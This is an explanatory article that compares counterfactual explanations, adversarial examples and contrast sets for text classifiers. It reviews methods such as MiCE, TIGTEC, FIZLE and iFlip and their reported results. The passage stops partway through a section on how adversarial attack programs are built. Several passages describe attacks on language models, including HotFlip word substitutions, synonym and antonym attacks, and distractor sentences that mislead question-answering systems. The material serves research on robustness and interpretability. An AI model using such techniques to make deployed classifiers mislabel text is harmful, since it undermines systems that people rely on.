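# Counterfactual explanations, adversarial examples and contrast sets for text classifiers: how they differ and where they are confused

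## What separates the three kinds of edited text?

Counterfactual explanations, adversarial examples and contrast sets are three kinds of slightly altered text that researchers use to study text classifiers. A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or not spam, or a favourable or unfavourable film review. Most of the examples below come from sentiment analysis, which sorts texts by the opinion they express, because a reader can check them at a glance. In all three cases, a person or a program changes a few words in an existing text and observes how the classifier responds. The three kinds differ in the purpose of the change and in what it must leave unchanged. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) complain that some papers confuse the terms in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a survey of ways to explain language models.

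### Predictions, gold labels and boundaries

A classifier takes an input x and returns one label from its list, the prediction f(x). The prediction is right if it matches the label that competent human readers give the same text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) call these human labels gold labels in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing. Here, y(x) is the gold label of x.

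Most classifiers learn from texts that people have labelled. Jurafsky and Martin give a toy example with five training snippets, three negative (one reads "just plain boring") and two positive (one reads "the most fun film of the summer"). For each label, their classifier multiplies the share of snippets with that label by the estimated probability of each word in the text under that label. "Predictable with no fun" scores 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ for negative and 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ for positive, so the prediction is negative. If the text is cut to "fun", the scores are about 0.018 for negative and 0.028 for positive, so the prediction changes to positive. The calculation ignores word order, so it can't take into account what "no" applies to.

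A decision boundary runs somewhere between those two texts. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) defines a decision boundary as a division of the possible inputs by label. A task's true boundary follows the gold labels, while a model's boundary follows its predictions. The model errs on exactly those texts where the two boundaries give different labels. Nobody can draw either boundary for a whole language, but one can inspect a small neighbourhood around a text. Gardner and colleagues take a text x and consider every text x′ within some distance ε of it, each with its correct label y′: {(x′, y′) | d(x, x′) < ε}. A small edit of x produces one text in that neighbourhood.

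The original text's gold label comes with the dataset, but the edited version is new and nobody has labelled it. In *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 90 native English speakers labelled texts that language models had edited. Their agreement was only moderate (Cohen's κ of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). When other models judged the texts, even the best model's estimate of the share of labels that had changed differed from the human figure by about 23 percentage points on average. So y(x′) is a human judgement, sometimes a contested one, and a label assigned by a program is only a guess at it.

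### Why anyone edits texts

Researchers usually evaluate a classifier by measuring its accuracy on test texts from the same source as the training texts. Gardner and colleagues point out that this can miss a model's reliance on accidental patterns in the dataset. In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where it does follow. Because this holds in both the training and test sets, a model can score well by treating "cat" as evidence that the sentence doesn't follow. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the label in the dataset but isn't what the task is about.

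An edit can show whether a classifier relies on a shortcut or does the intended task, because the rest of the text stays the same. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowd workers to revise film reviews so that the opposite label applied, changing only what was necessary. One neural network trained on the original reviews correctly labelled 79.3% of the original test reviews but only 55.7% of the revised ones, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The accuracy of BERT, a larger pretrained language model, fell less.

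Other edits test a single suspected cue. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) inserts actors' names into film reviews. It adds Adam Sandler's name, which the study associates with negative sentiment, to positive reviews and Freeman's to negative ones. The drop in accuracy compared with the clean reviews measures how much the classifier relies on the name.

This kind of test is still useful for large language models. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) replaced words with synonyms in the questions of three benchmarks and tested 23 models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this lowered accuracy by 7.72 percentage points on average, while rearranging the syntax lowered it by only 1.64. Part of the larger drop may come from synonyms that changed the meaning. In one of the paper's examples, the correct answer to a question about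 Abraham Maslow changes from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", which removes the term the question is about. Readers therefore have to check case by case whether the correct answer is still correct after an edit.

### Three questions to ask of an edited text

What is it for? Did its maker consult the model? Which label has to change? These questions sort most cases.

A counterfactual explanation is an edited text that helps explain one prediction. According to psychology research cited in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024), people generally want to know why one thing happened rather than another. An edited text can supply that comparison. If a classifier labels "I liked the movie" positive and "I hated the movie" negative, the verb made the difference. Making such an edit requires consulting the model,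 because the classifier f must give the edited text x′ a different label y′, so that f(x′) = y′, while x′ stays as close as possible to the original text x. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) defines counterfactual explanations by this change of prediction alone, whereas Madsen and colleagues hold that the gold label must change too.

An adversarial example is meant to make the model fail. The attacker starts with a text that the model labels correctly and looks for an edit that changes the model's prediction, f(x′) ≠ f(x), but not the true label, y(x′) = y(x), so the new prediction is wrong. Attackers usually query the model, often many times, but they don't have to. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added distracting sentences to the passages given to question-answering systems. One of their methods picks a distractor at random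 from a set approved by human checkers and never runs the system under attack. It still lowered the scores of the four main systems they tested from between 71 and 80 to between 39 and 47 out of 100.

Contrast sets test whether a model follows the true boundary around one test item, called the pivot. Experts, ideally the people who built the dataset, write several small edits of the pivot that typically change its gold label. They work without a model, because edits written while watching a model's output become skewed towards that model's quirks. A model's predictions are not part of the definition and are used only when someone scores the model on the finished set. Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets.

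### One sentence and three edits

The example below is invented, and so are the classifier's predictions.

| | Text | Gold label | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The film was gripping from start to finish | positive | positive |
| Edit A | The film was boring from start to finish | negative | negative |
| Edit B | The movie was riveting from start to finish | positive | negative |
| Edit C | The film should have been gripping from start to finish | negative | positive |

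Edits A and C resemble edits found in real data. Kaushik and colleagues list the most common changes their crowd workers made to film reviews, including swapping one modifier for another ("thoroughly captivating" became "thoroughly mind numbing") and recasting a fact as a hope ("is fantastic" became "is supposed to be fantastic"). The invented error on Edit C is also plausible. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of the features that text classifiers rely on, found that most of the ten leading features in SST-2, a collection of short film-review sentences, were lists of individual sentiment words such as "great", "excellent" and "admirable". A classifier that relies on such words would predict positive for Edit C because it contains "gripping".

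For an original that the classifier labels correctly, an edit can do four things:

| | Gold label stays | Gold label changes |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction stays | Harmless edit: the model is still right | Edit C: over-stability, an error |
| Prediction changes | Edit B: over-sensitivity, an error | Edit A: the model follows the change |

"The film was gripping from beginning to end" would be a harmless edit if the classifier still labelled it positive. A related term is "semi-factual", which the survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) uses for an altered input that leaves the outcome unchanged. Here, the semi-factual would be that even if the reviewer had written "from beginning to end", the prediction would still have been positive. But the term depends only on the prediction, so it would also cover Edit C.

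The two errors go by a confusing number of names. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, which deals with images, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call an adversarial example sensitivity-based if the prediction changes when it should not, and invariance-based if the prediction stays the same when it should change. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, call the two kinds "fickle" and "obstinate". Under their usage, Edit C is also an adversarial example because it produces an error. The more common, narrower sense requires an unchanged gold label, so only Edit B qualifies. Jia and Liang's distractors change the system's answer but not the correct one, which puts them in the same cell as Edit B, yet Jia and Liang call the fault overstability. They are referring to its cause, which is that the system fails to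 distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that only shares words with it.

The distinction between the two errors matters in practice because reducing one can increase the other. Chen and colleagues trained BERT on sentence pairs with random synonym swaps, a standard defence against edits like B. The success rate of synonym attacks fell from 36% to 11%, but the success rate of attacks that replaced a word with its antonym, which target errors like C, rose from 56% to 63%. The antonym figures are rough because an antonym does not always change the gold label, as an example from Chen and colleagues shows. But this problem affects the figures before and after training equally, so it does not readily explain the rise.

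The number of words changed does not determine which column of the table an edit belongs in. Edit A reverses the gold label by replacing one word, while Edit B replaces two words without changing the label. Text differs in this respect from images, which were the subject of much of the early work on adversarial examples. Jia and Liang observe that imperceptible noise cannot change what a picture shows, while a single word can drastically alter what a paragraph means. An attacker on an image classifier can therefore assume that small enough noise preserves the gold label, but an attacker on a text classifier has to justify that assumption even for a small edit.

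Both headings of the table also apply only if the original prediction was correct. Madsen and colleagues give an example of a wrong prediction, in which an imagined classifier labels the phrase "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" positive although its gold label is negative. An edit that flips this prediction and leaves the gold label negative would correct the error. It could not count as an adversarial example, though it might explain very well what had misled the classifier. With more than two labels, the gold label and the prediction can both change and the model can still be wrong. This happens if an edit turns a sports story into a business story and the prediction moves from sport to world news.

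### Why the text alone does not settle its kind

Edit A can be a counterfactual explanation. An analyst who wants to know why the classifier labelled the original positive tries replacements for "gripping", finds that "boring" flips the prediction, and shows the pair to a user. Both sides of the argument about gold labels would accept this as a counterfactual explanation, because the gold label changed along with the prediction.

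Edit A can also be an item in a contrast set. Someone building a film-review dataset might write the same sentence before any classifier has seen it, because a competent system should detect when praise turns into complaint. The sentence supports different conclusions in the two cases. The analyst searched for a replacement that flipped the prediction and would have discarded any that didn't, so the sentence is evidence about this prediction but not about how often the classifier handles such edits correctly. The dataset builder kept the sentence regardless of how the classifier might label it, so a score on many such sentences can measure how often the classifier handles them correctly.

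A third use of Edit A is as training data. When it is added to the training set with the label "negative", it becomes counterfactually augmented data, which is used to build a better classifier. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues distinguish this use from explanation by what the edit must flip. An edit must flip the classifier's prediction to explain it, and must flip the gold label to serve as new training data. Edit A flips both, so it can be used for either purpose.

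A program, like a sentence, can serve more than one of these purposes. HotFlip, published in 2018, was designed for adversarial attacks and searches for the word substitutions that most efficiently flip a classifier's output. McAleese and Keane used it as one of five methods for generating counterfactual explanations. They note that its substitutions may read unnaturally because the search ignores plausibility. That matters more to a user trying to learn from the result than to an attacker who only wants to flip the output.

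Edits B and C have fewer possible roles. Edit B is an adversarial example by the usual definition. It is also a counterfactual explanation by the definition in *iFlip*, provided someone shows it to explain the original prediction, but not by the stricter definition of Madsen and colleagues. Edit C cannot be a counterfactual explanation of the original prediction by any of these definitions, because it did not change the prediction. It would make a good contrast-set item, though. Gardner and colleagues give a model credit for contrast consistency only when it labels every item in a set correctly. In a set with the original as pivot and Edits A and C around it, the invented classifier labels two of the three items correctly, so it gets no credit.

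## How is a counterfactual explanation of a text classifier made?

Making a counterfactual explanation means searching for the nearest text that gets a different, chosen label. McAleese and Keane write this search as an optimisation problem:

argmin over x′ of d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = y′

Here d measures the distance between two texts, and y′ is the contrast label, a label the classifier could have given but didn't. In the invented example above, the contrast label is negative, and Edit A, which replaces "gripping" with "boring", is a candidate solution. The formula doesn't use the gold label, so a program can run the whole search without a human reader.

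Researchers put different constraints on the new label. *TIGTEC* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2023) defines a counterfactual example as the nearest text with any other label, f(x′) ≠ f(x). With two labels, this is the same as requiring a specific label, but with six topics it isn't. *A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) also requires the classifier's confidence in the new label to exceed a threshold. Without a threshold, an edit that moves a two-label classifier from 51% positive to 51% negative would count, although the classifier was nearly undecided both times.

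### Why an edit can explain a prediction

The answer to a "why" question depends on the alternative that the questioner has in mind. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, illustrate this with a quiz question about where you can find a clean pillow case that is not in use, to which the answer is "the drawer". The answer is not "on the bed" because the pillow case is not in use, and if you delete "not", the bed becomes the right answer. The answer is not "in the laundry hamper" because the pillow case is clean, and if you change "clean" to "dirty", the hamper becomes right. The explanation for each alternative is a different small edit to the question.

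Many older explanation methods highlight the words that contributed most to a prediction. Ross and colleagues object that a highlight doesn't specify the alternative to that prediction. For example, it might mark both "clean" and "not" without indicating which of them rules out the bed. An edit with a named contrast label does specify the alternative. It also fits a common account of causation that McAleese and Keane cite, on which C caused E if E would not have happened without C. Nobody can check such a claim directly for most events, but one can check it for a classifier by running the classifier again on the edited text.

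The second run shows only that this edit was enough to change this prediction. Other edits might have done it too, and if the edit changed several words, the run doesn't show which of them mattered. This is one reason Bhan and colleagues have their program produce several edits for each text and score how much they differ from one another.

### Why text is harder than tables

To find a counterfactual for a text classifier, a search has to replace one word with another and run the classifier to see whether its prediction changes. It can't move from "gripping" to "boring" in small, measurable steps, as it could with a number. For example, if a bank's program refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000, a search can try £31,000, then £32,000, and measure the size of each change in pounds.

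The number of possible edits is also very large. A 20-word sentence and a vocabulary of 30,000 words allow about 600,000 single-word replacements and about 170 billion two-word replacements. Most of the results are nonsense. A classifier may well change its label on nonsense, but that reveals little about how it handles the texts it was built for. Methods therefore need a way to keep the edited text close to natural language, and the formula above has no term for that.

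One way around the problem is to treat the text as a table. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) points out that the original counterfactual method, published by Martens and Provost in 2014, took text as input but treated it essentially as a set of words, ignoring order and grammar. Each word becomes a feature that is present or absent, and the search switches features off until the label changes. This works for a classifier that only counts words, but it is less suitable for a model that uses word order to distinguish "not good, just long" from "good, just not long".

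Researchers have not agreed on how to measure the distance d. They usually use word-level Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Edit A has a distance of one substitution, or 0.125 of the text's length, while Edit B has a distance of 0.25 although it doesn't change the opinion. Bhan and colleagues reject the measure for this reason and instead compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each text's meaning. The result then depends on which model produces the embeddings. If it is a sentiment classifier, two reviews with the same opinion get similar embeddings, whatever they are about. Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer (2024), in *CEval*, a benchmark for programs that write counterfactuals, say that the mixture of datasets and measures in use makes progress hard to assess.

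### MiCE, step by step

Ross and colleagues built MiCE (Minimal Contrastive Editing), and researchers often compare newer methods with it. MiCE uses two models, a predictor and an editor. The predictor is the classifier whose output needs explaining, and the editor is T5, a pretrained language model that can fill gaps in a text.

An ordinary gap-filler works poorly here because it tends to fill gaps in a review full of praise with more praise. The first stage of MiCE therefore trains the editor to follow a label. For each training text, the program computes a gradient for every token (a word or piece of a word), which measures how strongly a small change in the numbers representing that token would affect the predictor's score for the label. It masks the tokens with the largest gradients, between 20% and 55% of the text, writes the label in front of what remains, and trains the editor to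 restore the missing words. From many examples, the editor learns that gaps tend to contain praise in texts marked "positive" and complaints in texts marked "negative".

These labels can be gold labels or the predictor's own outputs. Ross and colleagues tried both, because a developer may have the labelled training data while an outside user has only the predictions.

The second stage makes the edit:

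1. The program takes as its contrast label the one that the predictor ranked second for the original text.
2. It masks the tokens with the largest gradients, puts the contrast label in front, and has the editor write 15 versions.
3. It does this for four different shares of masked text, which it picks by binary search between 0% and 55%. If masking one share produces a flip, it tries a smaller share next, and if not, a larger one.
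4. It runs the predictor on all the versions and ranks them by the probability of the contrast label.
5. If a version gets the contrast label, the search stops and returns it. Otherwise the three best versions go into another round, up to three rounds in all.

Carrying several candidates forward instead of only the best one is called beam search. It helps when an edit that looks second-best in one round leads to a flip in the next. It also takes more computation, because in every round after the first, the editor generates 180 versions and the predictor classifies them. Processing an average film review of about 230 tokens took roughly 15 seconds.

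One of the paper's examples comes from a reading test. The writer of a letter promises to meet Ann and her children at the train station, and the question is how they will travel. The predictor chose "by train". With "on foot" as the contrast label, MiCE replaced "the train station" with "your home on foot", and the prediction changed to "on foot". MiCE also changed "our town is small" to "our house is small", which has no obvious bearing on how they travel.

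In another example, a nervous passenger thanks the pilot for "those two trips" after one flight full of stunts, explaining that it was his first and his last. Asked how often he had gone up in the plane, the predictor wrongly answered "twice". When MiCE replaced "trips" with "tricks" and reworded the joke, the predictor gave the correct answer, "only once". A developer could reasonably suspect from this that the model takes jokes literally, but would need more than one passage to confirm it.

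### Flip rate, minimality and fluency

Ross and colleagues score edits on three measures, and most later papers use versions of them.

Flip rate is the share of texts for which the method finds an edit that gets the contrast label. Many authors call it validity.

Minimality is the word-level Levenshtein distance between the original and edited texts, divided by the number of words in the original. The name is slightly misleading because a lower score means a smaller edit.

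Fluency is measured by comparing how well a language model predicts the edited text and the original. The evaluators hide each token in turn, record the model's loss (how badly it predicts the hidden token), and divide the average loss on the edited text by the average loss on the original. A ratio of 1 means the model predicts both texts equally well, which suggests that the edit reads about as naturally as the original. The scoring model here was the pretrained T5 from which the editor had been trained, so its scores may be biased towards the editor's wording. Later studies mostly use perplexity, a related score in which a lower number means more predictable text. Neither score measures whether a sentence makes sense. Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem (2025), in *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification*, find fault with the usual measures and propose refined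 definitions of fluency and plausibility.

Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on IMDB film reviews, on Newsgroups messages sorted into six topics, and on RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading questions. The table gives the results with an editor trained on predicted labels. The last two columns are for a variant that masked random tokens during training instead of those with large gradients.

| Dataset | Flip rate | Share of text changed | Fluency ratio | Flip rate, random masking | Share changed, random masking |
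|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 100% | 17.3% | 0.981 | 100% | 25.7% |
| Newsgroups | 99.2% | 26.1% | 0.968 | 96.8% | 37.8% |
| RACE | 91.5% | 33.1% | 0.981 | 79.9% | 44.0% |

Training on gold labels instead made little difference except on RACE, where it raised the flip rate to 94.5%.

A high flip rate means little unless the size of the edits is reported with it, because almost any editor will eventually flip a two-label classifier given enough attempts. On IMDB, random masking matched the full method's 100% flip rate, and an editor with no special training reached 99.5%. But the edits grew from 17.3% of the text to 25.7% with random masking and to 36.0% without training. When Ross and colleagues removed the labels from both stages, the flip rate fell only to 99.4%, while the edits more than doubled in size, to 36.9%. Supplying the label in only one of the two stages reduced the edit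 size very little.

### Why MiCE's edits are not provably minimal

Despite its name, MiCE doesn't guarantee a minimal edit. Ross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe a stricter standard, under which an edit is minimal only if no smaller part of it would flip the prediction on its own. To test the edit to the letter to Ann, we would have to undo the change from "town" to "house" and run the predictor again. If the prediction were still "on foot", the edit would fail the standard.

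Checking whether every part of an edit is needed quickly becomes impractical. An edit with 10 separate changes has 1,022 smaller combinations to test. One that alters 17.3% of a 230-token review makes about 40 changes and has around a trillion. MiCE samples 15 of the many possible fillings for each mask, tries only a few masking percentages, and stops once an edit changes the classifier's prediction, without testing the smaller combinations. Because it masks whole stretches of text, its editor may also rewrite words that didn't need to change.

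The surplus is large in practice. Bhan and colleagues ran several methods on 1,000 IMDB reviews of at most 100 words. MiCE flipped 99.6% of the predictions and changed 18.0% of the words. CLOSS, which substitutes individual words, flipped 97.3% and changed only 2.3%. So for most of these reviews, a far smaller edit than MiCE's would have flipped the prediction. Bhan and colleagues attribute the gap to T5, which fills a masked stretch with text that can differ sharply from the original in length and meaning.

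Their own program, TIGTEC, changed 4.2% of the words with a success rate of 98.2%. It masks one important word at a time, has a BERT-type model propose up to 50 replacements, and gives each resulting text a cost:

cost(x′) = −( p(y′ | x′) − α · d(x, x′) )

The first term is the classifier's probability for the contrast label, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the original meaning, with α set to 0.3. The program continues from the text with the best combined score. It accepts an edit when the probability clears a margin, which for two labels meant at least 65%. In effect, this replaces the strict optimisation problem with one that penalises distance. The comparison somewhat favours TIGTEC, which could submit the closest of three attempts while MiCE and CLOSS had one each. The choice of which words to change matters here as well. In trials on IMDB texts, picking words at random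 instead of by the classifier's attention weights raised the share of changed words from 4.2% to 9.4%.

### Removing words, searching a hidden space, prompting a model

MiCE, CLOSS and TIGTEC all locate the influential words first and then write replacements, an approach that *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (2024) labels "Identify-and-then-Generate". The oldest method, SEDC by Martens and Provost, removes the influential words instead of replacing them. It is easy to follow, but its explanations are sentences with missing words.

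Another family of methods works in a latent space, where each text is a point described by a few hundred numbers. A program encodes the text, shifts the point a little, and decodes the result back into words, giving x′ = g⁻¹(g(x) + ε), where g is the encoder and ε the shift. This allows smaller steps than changing words directly, but a small step in the latent space may still change the text a lot. Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, change the representation for a different reason. Changing one attribute of a text and nothing else can describe something that would never plausibly occur, and working on the representation avoids having to write such a text.

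In *Does It Make Sense to Explain a Black Box With Another Black Box?*, Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët (2023) compared the families, calling methods that search among words "transparent" and those that search in a latent space "opaque". They ran six methods, two of them their own, on spam messages, fake news headlines and film-review sentences, with three classifiers per task and 100 texts for each combination. Growing Net, one of their own methods, looks up each word's synonyms, antonyms and closely related words in the lexical database WordNet, then tries replacing one word, then two, and so on until the label changes.

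On headlines and film reviews, the three transparent methods flipped 77% to 100% of predictions. The latent-space methods xSPELLS and cfGAN flipped 68% to 91% and 9% to 50%, respectively. Growing Net took 1 to 11 seconds per text, while xSPELLS took from 16 seconds to more than three and a half minutes. On spam, however, xSPELLS flipped 91% to 98% of predictions, while no transparent method exceeded 84%. Delaunay and colleagues suggest that text messages are harder to edit because of their informal spelling and special characters.

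A method can score well for plausibility and still produce nonsense, as the edits of "This is one of Polanski's best films" show. SEDC masked the last three words, and Growing Language, the other new method, changed "best" to "worst". cfGAN produced "this is one of shot kingdom intelligence' s all", yet it had the best plausibility score of the six methods. The evaluators computed that score from a language model's predictions. One bad output doesn't discredit an average, but it is a reason to read some of the edited texts before trusting the score.

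Delaunay and colleagues conclude that a latent space is often unnecessary for tasks like these, and they doubt whether explaining one black box with another makes sense. Their results support the first point better than the second. They left out MiCE because it requires too much computation, so they did not test the best-known method that searches over words directly but uses a large language model to fill them in. Anyone can also check that an edit changes the label by running the classifier, even if the process that found the edit is obscure. The better argument against latent-space methods is that their edits tend to be large, and a changed label does not help explain the original prediction if every word has changed too.

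Prompting is the newest approach and the simplest to set up. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) introduced FIZLE, which prompts a large language model with the text, its current label and the desired label, and asks for a minimal edit. To explain a classifier, the prompt must give the classifier's prediction as the current label, not the gold label. In a two-step version, the model first lists the words that matter, then edits only those. Other researchers use similar prompts to have language models explain their own predictions, as in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026).

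McAleese and Keane compared both FIZLE versions, running on GPT-4-Turbo, with three older methods: HotFlip, CLOSS and Polyjuice. HotFlip and CLOSS both use the classifier's gradients, but CLOSS considers only substitutes that a language model rates as plausible. Polyjuice is a small language model trained to write counterfactuals, and it does not use the classifier. They tested the methods with BERT as the classifier, on 1,000 film-review snippets from SST-2 and 1,000 pairs from QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. Similarity in the table is 1 minus the normalised Levenshtein distance, so a higher score means a smaller edit.

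| Method | SST-2: flip rate | Similarity | Perplexity | QNLI: flip rate | Similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 0.86 | 653 | 88% | 0.92 | 132 |
| CLOSS | 96% | 0.75 | 489 | 99% | 0.95 | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 0.53 | 139 | 39% | 0.69 | 80 |
| FIZLE, one step | 88% | 0.70 | 277 | 42% | 0.77 | 69 |
| FIZLE, two steps | 85% | 0.72 | 312 | 26% | 0.85 | 80 |

McAleese and Keane read this as a trade-off. Methods with access to the classifier's gradients flip predictions reliably but produce less natural text, while language models produce more natural text but flip predictions less reliably. Part of the language models' advantage in perplexity comes from rewriting more. On SST-2, the methods that changed the original most had the lowest perplexity, because a language model that replaces a reviewer's clumsy phrase with its own makes the text more predictable.

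FIZLE may collapse on QNLI because the edits that would change the classifier's prediction are harder to guess there than in sentiment analysis, where replacing "liked" with "hated" works on nearly any classifier. Whether a sentence answers a question depends on subtler cues, and BERT may rely on cues that no outsider would think of. CLOSS tests its substitutions on the classifier as it searches, whereas FIZLE makes one attempt without checking the result. GPT-4-Turbo is several generations old, and a stronger model would probably guess better, but it would still have no feedback from the classifier.

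### Giving the language model information about the classifier

The two-step version of FIZLE did worse on QNLI than the one-step version, although its designers had hoped that naming the important words first would help. One possible reason is that the model may name words that are not in the text. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) report in *FITCF* that this happened in 64.5% of cases when they ran FIZLE with the model Llama3-8B on AG News, a collection of news items on four topics.

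A program called ZeroCF computes which words contributed most to a BERT classifier's prediction and puts them in the prompt of a language model, which then edits the text. FitCF adds worked examples to the prompt. To make them, it groups the dataset's texts by similarity, picks typical ones from each group, has ZeroCF edit them, and keeps only the edits that change BERT's prediction. The prompt for each new text includes 8 or 10 of these pairs of original and edited texts.

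FitCF had a higher flip rate than FIZLE, Polyjuice and the adversarial attack program BAE with all three language models tested. The gain was small where FIZLE already did well, as on SST-2 with Llama3-8B, where FIZLE reached 95.5% and FitCF between 99.8% and 100%. On AG News with the larger Qwen2.5-72B, the flip rate rose from 21.5% with FIZLE to between 39% and 77% with FitCF, depending on how FitCF identified the important words. FitCF also made larger edits there, with an average distance of 0.33 to 0.99 compared with FIZLE's 0.22, and the highest flip rate came with the largest edits.

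The worked examples seem to affect the flip rate most. With half as many, the flip rate of Qwen2.5-72B on AG News fell to between 13.5% and 18%. Leaving out the important words, or the check that the examples flip the label, usually lowered the rate by only a few percentage points. The exception was the variant that used simple gradients, where either omission lowered it by more than 35 points.

The experiment can show only a limited amount about explaining a classifier, because BERT supplied the important words and checked the examples, but the final flip rate refers to the language model's own classifications. The words that are important to BERT's classifications may not be important to Llama's or Qwen's. Because the same model writes the edit and judges it, a low flip rate could also mean either that the edit was poor or that the model's classification was hard to change. Wang, Feldhus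 and colleagues favour the second explanation for Qwen2.5-72B, the largest and least successful of their three models.

In iFlip, a program by Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), a language model edits the text and a separate BERT classifier labels the result. The program stops if the label is the desired one. Otherwise, the language model tries again with feedback, which may be the classifier's confidence, a list of the words that influenced the classifier most, or the language model's written critique of its own attempt. They compared iFlip with FIZLE, with CGG, which gives the language model a list of influential words, and with Causal What-Ifs, which revises its edits by self-reflection.

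Averaged over three language models and three datasets, iFlip raised the flip rate by 78.8% relative to these baselines and lowered similarity by 4.95%. The trade-off was worse than average on some datasets. With Llama3.3-70B on film reviews, iFlip with written critiques flipped 99.6% of predictions, compared with 92.4% for FIZLE, and its edits were slightly closer to the originals. On AG News it flipped 90.0%, compared with 41.6% for FIZLE, but similarity fell from 0.71 to 0.53. An editor can reverse the opinion words in a film review and leave the rest alone, but may have to replace much of a sports report's content to make a classifier label it as business.

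To test how much the feedback contributes, Wang, Wang and Feldhus ran the smallest of their models, OLMo2-7B, both without feedback and with a list of randomly chosen words in place of the influential ones. The table compares their flip rates with those of FIZLE's single attempt. In the SNLI pairs, the program edited either the first sentence (the premise) or the second (the hypothesis).

| | IMDb | AG News | SNLI, premise | SNLI, hypothesis |
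|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE, one attempt | 58.5% | 30.8% | 30.5% | 40.4% |
| iFlip, no feedback | 96.4% | 74.2% | 50.8% | 77.8% |
| iFlip, random words | 97.0% | 79.4% | 67.2% | 76.4% |
| iFlip, classifier's confidence | 96.4% | 78.4% | 66.0% | 82.6% |
| iFlip, written critique | 98.4% | 73.5% | 63.8% | 77.0% |

Wang, Wang and Feldhus conclude that feedback generally helps, but their table suggests that most of the gain comes from making several attempts and stopping at the first that works. Random words as feedback did about as well as a considered critique, and better on two of the four tasks. Stopping matters because further revision sometimes undoes a successful flip. Similarly, in MiCE, even an untrained editor reached a nearly perfect flip rate on film reviews once the search allowed it enough tries.

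The same paper includes a user study, which is uncommon in this field. Three participants rated edits of 10 AG News items on a six-point scale. For overall satisfaction, iFlip with written critiques averaged 5.13, FIZLE 2.93 and CGG 2.67, and the methods ranked in the same order for completeness and feasibility. The participants agreed fairly well, but the sample is very small. The ratings may also largely reflect the flip rates, because Wang, Wang and Feldhus attribute the low scores of the other two methods partly to edits that failed to change the prediction. The study did not test whether seeing the edits helped participants predict the classifier's behaviour, which would be a more direct test of an explanation.

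Newer work trains the language model to balance flipping the prediction against keeping the edit small. In *MACRO*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a model write several edits of each text. They score each edit by a weighted sum that rewards a flip and penalises changed words, then train the model to prefer the highest-scoring edit to the lowest. Across four models and seven languages, this raised the flip rate by a relative 12.55% over step-by-step prompting without making the edits larger. The models explained their own predictions, so the result may not carry over to explaining a separate classifier.

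A single flip rate is also too coarse for some tasks. A restaurant review may praise the food and criticise the service, and a classifier may label each aspect separately. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) counts an edit as valid only if it flips the prediction for the chosen aspect and leaves all the others unchanged. It also tracks how often edits that passed the automatic filter describe one aspect in contradictory terms, such as "poor and smooth".

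## How is an adversarial text made, and does it keep its meaning?

An adversarial text must change the classifier's prediction without changing the gold label. A program can check the prediction by running the classifier again, but checking the label requires human judgement. Attack programs therefore compute a substitute for that judgement, usually a score for how similar the altered text is to the original. The main dispute about adversarial texts is whether this substitute works.

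### Why a change to a text can't be invisible

People who attack image classifiers can keep an image's meaning by making changes too small to see. This doesn't work for text, because a reader can see every replaced word (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, 2018).

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) replaces the idea of an indistinguishable change with four kinds of condition on an edit, illustrated with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" violates a condition on meaning, and changing "compare" to "compares" violates one on grammar. Garbling the spelling of several words exceeds a limit on the number of changed characters. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the sense and the grammar but violates a condition on suspicion, because a reader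 may suspect tampering. Not every attacker needs to meet all four conditions. For example, people who download a pirated document may know about the changes and not mind.

None of these conditions explicitly requires the gold label to stay the same. Preserving the meaning should usually preserve the label too, but Morris and colleagues give an exception. If the task is to tell modern English from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. An edit can also change the meaning without changing the label. For example, a film review that says "hilarious" instead of "gripping" means something different but is still favourable.

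### Goal, edits, constraints and search

Most attack programs have the same four parts. These can be illustrated with an invented review, "The film was gripping from start to finish", which the classifier correctly labels positive.

- The goal is a wrong label. The attacker may accept any wrong label or insist on a particular one, which comes to the same thing when there are only two labels.
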